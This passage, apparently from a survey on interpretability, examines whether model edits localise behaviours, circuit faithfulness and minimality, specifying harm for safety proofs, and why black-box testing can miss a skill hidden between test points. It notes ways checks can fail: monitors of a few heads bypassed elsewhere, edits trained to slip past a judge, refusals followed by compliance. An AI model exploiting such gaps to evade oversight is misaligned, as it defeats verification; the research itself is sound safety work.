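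The conclusion follows only if editing other components would have worked less well. On Gemma, the inverse mask did almost as well as the chosen mask, which suggested that this condition may not always hold.

### Truthfulness at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the missing premise on a well-known result. An earlier team had made a language model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads. Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-7B with 1,024 heads, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

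To choose the heads, the researchers ran the model on truthful and untruthful answers and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from this output whether the answer was truthful, and they kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The edit added to each chosen head's output a vector pointing from the head's average output on untruthful answers to its average on truthful ones. A judge model then scored how truthful and informative the new answers were.

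At this stage the 16 chosen heads looked special. Wang and Veitch made the same kind of edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the chosen heads scored far higher. Edits at the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

The comparison was unfair, though, because the choice of heads and the vectors both came from the same recorded outputs. If a head's outputs barely separate true answers from false ones, its vector will be mostly noise, and the edit may fail there even if a better edit would succeed. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the model to favour the truthful answer in each pair, but allowed only one kind of change to a layer's output:

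$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h.$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream after the layer, $o$ holds the outputs of all the layer's heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream. Training sets the vectors $a$ and $b_h$, and $S$ is the set of heads through which the edit may write.

With every head in $S$, the trained model was almost perfectly truthful and informative, and it did about as well with only the 16 chosen heads. But the random heads that had failed under the simpler edit now often did just as well, which weakens what would otherwise look like very strong evidence for the location. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each did as well as all the heads together, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

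The single-head edits are not fully local, because their strength $a \cdot o$ can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. Edits to the chosen heads had the same advantage, so this doesn't strengthen the case for those heads. The chosen heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit cannot by itself establish where a behaviour is located.

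The claim that an edit has "located" a behaviour can be weak or strong. In the weakest sense, a behaviour is located wherever an edit can change it, so any successful edit locates it. In the strongest sense, the location must be unique, or at least necessary for the behaviour. Someone who wanted to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would need the strongest sense, because otherwise a change elsewhere could make the model untruthful without affecting those heads.

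### Tracing facts and editing them

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already found a similar gap for single facts. ROME's designers used causal tracing, a form of patching, to choose which layer to edit. The researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the fact's subject, restores the clean activations a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In one example about the Space Needle, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The layers that restore the probability presumably carry the fact.

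Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. If facts are stored where tracing finds them, edits should work best there. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

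ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success, other editing methods, a second dataset and a second model. They also made the editing task more like tracing. The link between tracing and edit success was strongest when they trained the model to give the correct answer from the noised input, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

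They suggest that a transformer builds up a fact over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds where information passes through the unedited model, which may not be the best place to edit the fact.

Later work on facts mostly agrees. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares ordinary language models with diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The best layers to edit overlapped with the layers identified by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly. The best site was similar in both kinds of model, but edits that inserted longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models, which shows that editing at the right location does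 not guarantee success.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, use edits to search for the location of a mechanism. They edit a fact in Gemma-2-2B, record which of the model's features (learned units that tend to stand for one concept each) appear or disappear, and then patch those features in the unedited model. In a test on 24 edits, patching the top 5% of the features that appeared raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen for their influence on that answer. The features that disappeared were no better at suppressing the old answer than features chosen for influence, and in one version of the test they were worse. This suggests that an edit reveals more about what it added than about the mechanism it replaced.

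### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

The first premise has problems too. Using EAP-IG, Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole components are barely specific to a task, while circuits of neurons vary from one example to the next. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, copying colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

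The same pattern appeared with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer. In the table, reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's.

| Units and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
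|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Features did not solve the problem: in Gemma-2-2B they behaved much like neurons.

On five of the six tasks, ablating the whole-component circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. But a circuit can pass this random control and still show almost nothing about its own task, because the model uses the same components for every task. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

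The two search methods also selected different components for the same task. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For whole components, EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method thus affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, so a claim to have edited "the addition circuit" means little if the method isn't specified.

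### When an ablation seems to fail

It is just as risky to conclude that a component is unimportant because ablating it changes little, since later components may compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it by comparing a head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with how much the logit falls when the head is ablated. If the direct effect is 0.5 but ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair.

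Researchers first saw backup heads take over from ablated main heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more to the answer, and some late MLP blocks that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the backups in this model.

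Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that ablation improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream to some smaller $S'$, and this scales up everything that remains. If $\ell$ is the original logit and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

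$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d.$$

With $\ell = 10$, $S/S' = 1.02$ and $\Delta d = -0.5$, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. On their account, some later components always counteract an earlier one in proportion to its signal. Ablating the earlier component removes the signal, so the opposition disappears too. The later components were already active before the ablation, and none switch on in response to the damage.

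They tested this in four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied these neurons' signal by a dose $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal of the opposite statement), and measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost would produce a bend in the graph. A counterweight would produce a straight line,

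$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. These results are good evidence that counterweights cause some of what looks like repair, but weaker evidence that they cause most of it, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for their visible link to words about truth and falsehood.

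If a counterweight has relaxed, the ablated component did help produce the behaviour, and the ablation only understates its contribution. If there is a bypass, the circuit may also be real, but the model can still produce the behaviour without that circuit, so the edit has not removed the skill. Ablating the suspected backup together with the original component helps distinguish the two cases, because the behaviour should disappear if the backup is a bypass, while little more should change if it is a counterweight that has already relaxed.

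### Whether location can still matter

A defender of localisation can accept all these results and still argue that, in a fair comparison, some locations are better to edit than others. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, provide the best evidence for this. They edited three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sport each model associates with 16 or 64 athletes. One set of edits changed only the MLP layers where the model looks up an athlete's sport. The researchers found these layers by training probes and noting where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. Other sets changed either components that tracing had selected for their effect on the output or random components. All these locations contained the same number of trainable weights.

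When Guo and colleagues asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format, the lookup edits produced the new answer more often than edits at any other location, by over 40%. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after the lookup edits, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by tracing. Guo and colleagues conclude that the edits guided by tracing mostly changed how the model reads out a fact and left the fact in place.

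The advantage was much smaller when they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once. Still, location had a large effect on results in tests that went beyond the wording used in training. Wang and Veitch did not run relearning tests on their random heads, so they may have missed such a difference.

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) also supports the defender. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects of training small added modules differed by layer, and most of these differences remained when the modules had roughly equal capacity.

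*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for skills. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve another ability, and updated only the 800 weight matrices in the arithmetic circuit. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. The circuit had moved during training, especially its attention parts. Training the matrices in the circuit that appeared after unrestricted training did give a clear advantage, which suggests that location mattered but that the original model's circuit was a poor guide to which matrices to train.

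### What a control must include

A fair control must match the edit in more than the number of components. Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that each alternative location needs an edit optimised for it. Li and Subramani's results show that the alternatives should include the circuits of other tasks, because random sets are too weak a baseline.

Random controls also need repeated draws. *DV-Lens* (2026) reports a success rate of 30.82% for edits along chosen directions and 3.13% for random edits of the same size. The gap is large, but the paper uses only one random draw per setting, so we can't tell how much the random results vary. Researchers can't assume that random edits do nothing, either. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), random vectors pushed some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English.

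In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind a code model's choice of programming language, in 15 combinations of model and language. They used 30 random sets as controls for each comparison and corrected for the number of tests. One of the 15 circuits beat its controls when the search could keep 12 components, and six did when it could keep 40. Researchers therefore need to fix the limit on components in advance or report results for several limits.

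Even a well-matched random edit can be too weak a control. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, had models answer questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, then tested whether they used this cue again when explaining their answers. In the strongest case, a direction fitted to the cue predicted it very accurately, and editing along that direction changed the explanation's next-token probabilities more than editing along a matched random direction did. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled, the resulting direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named.

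Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how much a method's edits change the activations, because two vectors of equal length can change them by different amounts. One of the four models passed its main control, but its edits differed in size from the control's, and that difference could explain the result.

Researchers must also choose the location before they see which edits work. Park and Jo chose layers by their editing results, which is sensible for someone who only wants a good edit, but the edit's success is then no longer evidence that the layers held the fact. If the chosen location does no better than its control, Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion that its role is "not established", since the model might use the information through a route the edit did not touch.

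## What must be specified before a mechanism can be checked

Better controls can't settle a claim that nobody has stated exactly. "This circuit closes quotation marks" sounds checkable, but a solver could do nothing with it. The sentence leaves open which texts count, what the circuit's output is compared with, and what happens to the rest of the model while the circuit runs. Somani filled these gaps for a three-edge quote-closing circuit in a modified model about the size of GPT-2 small:

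| Part of the claim | Somani's choice |
|---|---|
| Exact object | The circuit computed in exact fractions, not the floating-point program |
| Declared domain | 1,280 fixed prompts |
| Outputs compared | Which of two tokens, the single or the double mark, has the higher logit |
| Removed parts | Every edge outside the circuit contributes zero |
| Tolerance | None: the choice of mark must be right on every prompt |
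| Specification | A short symbolic program that returns the correct mark |

Changing the choice in any row changes the claim and may change the answer. The exact object matters, for example, because the running program rounds its numbers. Uddin and colleagues used this rounding to construct a claim with no margin that the solver proved but the program violated by about $10^{-16}$.

The choice of outputs can make a claim much weaker than it sounds. Somani's circuit could give an unrelated word a higher logit than either quotation mark and still pass, because the check compares only the two marks. A check could instead compare all the logits and allow each to differ by at most a tolerance $\delta$. The answer could still change, because the top token's logit could fall by $\delta$ while a rival's rises by $\delta$. The answer is guaranteed to stay the same only where the top token leads by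 more than $2\delta$.

Whether neurons count as important can depend on whether their activations are set to zero or replaced with activations from other inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly vary from one question to the next, so they supply a constant that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about the particular city.

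### Faithfulness, equivalence, necessity and invariance

With these choices made, one can write the usual claims about circuits as formulas. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit and $D$ the declared domain, and let $d(F, x)$ be the answer that a network $F$ gives on input $x$, counting only the tokens under comparison. Somani defines four properties:

- **Faithfulness:** $d(C, x) = d(M, x)$ for every $x$ in $D$. The circuit gives the same answer as the full model.
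- **Functional equivalence:** $d(C, x) = P(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$, where $P$ is the reference program. The circuit gives the specified answer.
- **Necessity:** for every edge $e$ in $C$, there is some $x$ in $D$ with $d(C \setminus e,\, x) \ne d(C, x)$. Removing any one edge changes at least one answer.
- **Invariance:** $d(C, x) = d(C, x')$ for all $x$ and $x'$ in $D$ that differ only in ways declared irrelevant, such as the words between the quotation marks.

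Where the model makes mistakes, a circuit can't be both faithful to the model and equivalent to $P$, because a faithful circuit reproduces the mistakes. Someone who searches for a circuit that matches $P$ may therefore find one that the model doesn't normally rely on. Equivalence implies invariance if $P$ ignores the irrelevant differences, so invariance is most useful when nobody has a complete reference program.

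Necessity is a weaker condition than its name suggests, because one changed answer among 1,280 is enough to satisfy it. The formula also compares the circuit with a smaller circuit, rather than the full model with an ablated model, so an edge can be necessary in this sense even when the full model has a route around it. None of the four properties requires the circuit to be specific to its task, and Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks lacked this specificity.

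For continuous regions, Hadad and colleagues define faithfulness with a tolerance. If $\alpha$ holds the values given to the removed parts, the circuit must satisfy

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_M(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region } Z.$$

Here $\alpha$ is fixed, for instance at zero, so the circuit might pass only because that value happens to suit it. They therefore add a second requirement, which holds the input fixed and lets $\alpha$ range over every set of values that the removed parts take on some input in a region. Their search algorithms find circuits in small vision networks that meet this requirement.

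### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want a circuit with nothing superfluous in it, but "minimal" has at least four meanings. Hadad and colleagues separate them with a toy network that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its six components are

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

Here $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The output is the XOR of all six components. Anything XORed with itself gives 0, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the network returns $x_2$. A removed component contributes 0. A circuit counts as faithful if it returns $x_2$ for all four possible inputs.

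| Kind of minimality | Requirement on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

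The whole network is quasi-minimal because removing $v_1$ leaves an output of 0. It isn't locally minimal, since $v_6$ does nothing. (Hadad and colleagues use $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal too.)

In $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ leaves $x_2 \oplus x_1$, and removing $v_1$ leaves 0, so every component looks essential when tested alone. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which still returns $x_2$. The pair $\{v_2, v_4\}$ also returns $x_2$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Neither of its components works without the other, yet the pair is twice the size of $\{v_1\}$.

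For a circuit that already matches its reference program, Somani's necessity property is local minimality. Removing any single edge breaks the match, but it might still be possible to remove two edges together without breaking it.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

The pair $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and the single component $v_1$ share no components, yet both are faithful and subset-minimal circuits. So are the other three pairs that combine one copy of $x_1$ with one copy of $x_1 \oplus x_2$. A proof that any one of these five circuits computes $x_2$ would be correct, but it would give no reason to call that circuit the mechanism.

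Ablating $v_1$ in the full network makes the output 0 on every input instead of $x_2$. Ablating $v_2$ and $v_4$ as well restores the output $x_2$, because $v_3 \oplus v_5 = x_2$. A claim that an edit removed a skill therefore has to be about the output of the whole edited model.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations of networks by asking whether only one explanation meets the field's own criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for a program to list every circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

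Starting from a candidate algorithm did not identify a unique mechanism. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched a network for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables would. They found a total of 159 ways to map the two algorithms perfectly onto the same network.

Many of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two, so the counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. But when the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. This gives some hope for language models, which must fit many tasks into the same weights.

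Two largely different circuits in GPT-2 are each sufficient for the same behaviour by the usual standards, and removing either one destroys it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched the model for circuits that identify indirect objects, and penalised each new search for reusing edges that an earlier one had chosen. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. With the rest of the model set to zero, each circuit picked the right name over the wrong one every time. When either circuit was removed, the remaining edges scored about 46%, close to chance.

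These searches optimise for circuits that work alone, so they may assemble routes that the intact model hardly uses. Choosing between two names is also an easy test to pass. Still, anyone who reported only one of the two circuits would have had good evidence for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also cites earlier work in which several pathways in the intact Llama-2 7B wrote the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning.

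Small groups of neurons show the same ambiguity. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed Qwen3-1.7B's answer to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough. Across three models, copying the full group changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer, as measured by the logits of the two answers.

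More demanding tests can sometimes distinguish between circuits that reproduce the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which two nodes, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input bit $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce the output, and $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tie for smallest. Forcing $A$ to 0 while $X = 1$ leaves the full network's output at 1, because $B$ is still on, but changes the output of the circuit $\{A\}$ to 0. The same test on $B$ eliminates $\{B\}$. Only $\{A, B\}$ behaves like the full network under every such intervention, so preferring the smallest circuit would have excluded the right answer here.

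Researchers may also run every available test and still have conflicting explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They propose judging such rivals by qualities that philosophers of science value, including simplicity, success on new data, and resistance to ad hoc adjustment. These qualities are reasons to prefer one explanation, but a checker can't use them to prove it correct. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control the model may not need to choose.

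### Checking the intermediate steps

An explanation usually describes a sequence of steps, and two explanations that always give the same final answer may differ in their steps. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) set out axioms for checking each step as well as the final answer. They divide the model into consecutive parts and require the explanation to be a program with one step $h_i$ for each part.

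The model works with vectors and the program with symbols, so the analyst must supply translations both ways. The function $\alpha_i$ turns the model's activations after part $i$, written $a_i$, into symbols. The function $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into activations. Let $s_i$ be the program's own symbols after step $i$, and let $T_i(a)$ be the final output when the model continues from activations $a$ after part $i$. For inputs drawn from a stated distribution, each of the following must hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$:

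1. $\alpha_i(a_i) = s_i$. The program, run from the start, reaches the same state as the model.
2. $\alpha_i(a_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1}))$. Each step is right when it starts from the model's actual state.
3. $T_i(\gamma_i(s_i)) = T_i(a_i)$. Replacing everything up to part $i$ with the program leaves the model's output unchanged.
4. $T_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1})))) = T_i(a_i)$. Replacing part $i$ alone does the same.

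The second and fourth axioms test steps one at a time. The first and third catch errors that build up from step to step, which most earlier validations had not measured.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause requires at least one of two conditions to hold, such as "$x_0$ is true or $x_1$ is false". In their explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer each test the formula against certain assignments of true and false to the variables. The model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons fires.

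One description of the neurons treats each as a list of assignments, any of which can make it fire. A second uses a decision tree for each neuron, so that some assignments can also suppress it. The simpler description disagreed with the model's final answer on at most 0.29% of formulas, compared with 1.28% for the trees. But it was wrong about the neurons' actual states on up to 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the trees. Checking only the outputs would therefore have favoured the description that is less accurate about the inside of the model.

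But the axioms are only as strict as the translations. Palumbo and colleagues tested a published explanation of a model that adds numbers modulo 113 (it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). The explanation's intermediate values are continuous, so requiring exact equality would have been too strict. When they counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, the match was perfect. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the first two axioms failed on essentially every input. The lenient rule ignores differences that don't matter, but it also makes the check of internal states closer to another check of outputs. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary conditions that may not be sufficient, and even if one program satisfies them, a rival program might satisfy them too.

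### Specifying harm

Everything so far has assumed that someone can state the behaviour itself. For modular addition this is easy. "The answer equals $a + b \bmod p$" is decidable, meaning that a program can settle whether any given answer satisfies it. Uddin and colleagues write the removal of a skill $A$ as

$$g_A(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } R_A,$$

where $g_A$ is the edited model's output for the skill and $R_A$ is the region in which the skill used to produce a positive output. Their skills all follow computable rules, so they can say exactly where each skill should operate and what counts as its absence.

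They also state the strongest objection to using their approach for safety, which is that people disagree about whether a given output shows a harmful skill, and no program can settle the question. Without a specification, the solver has nothing to negate, so a proof can't begin, however fast the solver is.

Uddin and colleagues call harm "in general, undecidable", but the main difficulty is specifying which answers are harmful. There are finitely many answers of any fixed length, so a program could in principle look each one up in a table. But nobody could fill in the whole table, and reasonable people would disagree about the entries. The same paragraph about a toxin may help a poisoner or a doctor, and nobody can tell which from the text alone.

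The objection applies mostly to removal. To specify what an edit must preserve, an engineer can require the edited model to stay within a tolerance of the original on a declared list or region of harmless inputs. This needs no definition of a good answer, but it also preserves the original's mistakes.

For removal, one reply is to prove something about a proxy, such as refusal. A developer might try to prove that the edited model's most likely first token begins a refusal on every prompt in some domain. But the proof covers only the proxy. A model can begin with a refusal and then comply, and a deployed model often samples its tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes the second point, that one safe response to a prompt doesn't show how much probability the model gives to harmful ones. A list of banned phrases has a similar weakness, since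 the model can express the same content in other words.

A second reply accepts a fallible judge and makes the claim probabilistic. Let $J(x, y)$ be 1 if the judge, usually another language model, considers answer $y$ to prompt $x$ harmful, and 0 otherwise. The quantity to bound is then

$$p_J(x) = \sum_y \Pr(y \mid x)\, J(x, y),$$

the total probability of answers that the judge would flag, up to some maximum length. This is an exact mathematical quantity even though harm is not. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops formal bounds on the probability of harmful outputs, so the approach can yield guarantees as well as estimates.

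The judge may not flag every harmful answer, so the true probability of a harmful answer is at most $p_J(x)$ plus the probability of a harmful answer that the judge misses. If a proof shows that $p_J(x)$ is below 0.1%, but the judge misses harmful answers with a total probability of 2%, up to 2.1% of answers could be harmful. No proof about the model can bound the second term, because it depends on how the judge compares with people's considered views. Training an edit against the judge may also increase this term, by teaching the model to produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

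Judges also err in the other direction. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against OpenAI's published rules for its assistants. Under one rule, models should help prevent imminent harm but avoid advice that could cause injury if improper. The judges applied this wording too literally and marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. The researchers thought the wording was partly at fault. If an editor used these judges as the specification, a proof that the edit met it would show that the model had stopped giving first-aid advice.

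The third option is to narrow the claim until people can agree on it. *Lumos* (2025), a system for writing and certifying specifications of language models, includes a safety specification built on seven questions about buying illegal drugs without getting caught. The specification links questions with related meanings. Each conversation follows these links for three turns, and the model passes if all three responses are safe. Agreement is easier here because the topic is specific. But if each question must link to the one before it, at most 38 sequences of three questions are possible, and a model that passes on all of them may still help someone who asks a question outside the seven. The certificate is also statistical, based on 1,000 sampled conversations, and something must still judge whether each response is safe.

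## What testing and statistics can establish about a circuit or an edit

An exact specification lets a tester score each input as a pass or a fail, but the scores don't cover untested inputs. Uddin and colleagues proved that more testing of the usual kind cannot solve this problem when the claim covers a continuous region. For any finite set of test points, some edited network passes every test but keeps the supposedly removed skill in part of the region, and that part can be as small as one likes.

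### A skill hidden between the test points

A network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 is enough to show how this works. Suppose the skill counts as removed wherever the output is zero or less, and a tester tries $x = 0$, 0.005, 0.010 and so on up to 1. No test falls between 0.500 and 0.505. Three ReLU neurons can fill part of that gap:

$$\mathrm{tent}(x) = 1000\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.502) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.503) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.504)].$$

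Below 0.502 all three neurons are off and the sum is zero. From 0.502 to 0.503 only the first is on, and the sum rises to 1 with a slope of 1000. The second neuron then changes the slope to −1000, which brings the sum back to zero at 0.504. Above 0.504 the third neuron makes the slopes cancel, so the sum stays at zero.

Let the edited network's output be $\mathrm{tent}(x) - 0.5$. The output equals −0.5 at all 201 test points, so the tester reports that the skill is gone. But it is positive between 0.5025 and 0.5035, with a peak of 0.5 at $x = 0.503$.

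An edit can easily produce this network. Before the edit, the network could also have had a main circuit for the skill, strong enough to outweigh the −0.5 wherever the skill should operate. Ablating that circuit leaves only the tent and the constant, and the tent is a bypass that works on a thousandth of the inputs. The edit doesn't affect a second skill that uses separate neurons, so it also passes every check that the second skill is preserved.

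If a tester follows fixed rules and tries finitely many inputs, any procedure that ever approves a good edit also approves a bad one, even when each input is chosen based on the earlier outputs. Suppose the tester approves an edit that really did remove the skill. Adding a tent in a gap between the tested inputs, tall enough to lift the output above zero, leaves the outputs on those inputs unchanged. The tester therefore chooses the same inputs and approves the altered network too.

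Uddin and colleagues built an example with two input variables. The edited network passed tests at 40,401 grid points and 300 random points, but the solver found an input on which the skill survived. The skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide, which lay between test points 0.002 apart.

They also looked for such cases in trained networks not designed to deceive a tester. They found none among 160 networks with two or three inputs, and three among 160 with four or five inputs. Each of the three edits passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, as well as the preservation checks, before the solver refuted it. Ordinary training can therefore produce such cases, though three in tiny networks don't show how common they are in a language model.

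### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to deterministic tests that treat the model as a black box, meaning that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. It doesn't apply to methods that read the weights, such as solvers. Even a little knowledge of the weights can turn the same 201 tests into a proof. Suppose we calculate from the weights that the output's slope never exceeds 50 in magnitude. Every $x$ lies within 0.0025 of a test point, where the output is −0.5, so the output cannot exceed $-0.5 + 50 \times 0.0025 = -0.375$. The tent can fit between test points only because it is much steeper, with a slope of 1000.

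The theorem also requires a continuous region, because a tester can run every prompt on a finite list. The set of all texts up to a given length is also finite, but it is far too large to test in full.

The theorem doesn't cover random tests either, because nobody can place a tent between test points that haven't been drawn yet. If the skill survives on a share $p$ of the domain, $n$ independent uniform draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For the tent above, $p$ is 0.001, so a thousand draws would all miss it 37% of the time, and ten thousand would all miss it about once in 22,000 times.

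The pockets in the trained networks were much smaller. Uddin and colleagues drew 2 million random points and hit none of them. To find what this rules out, one looks for the share at which so many misses would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{2{,}000{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{2{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-6}.$$

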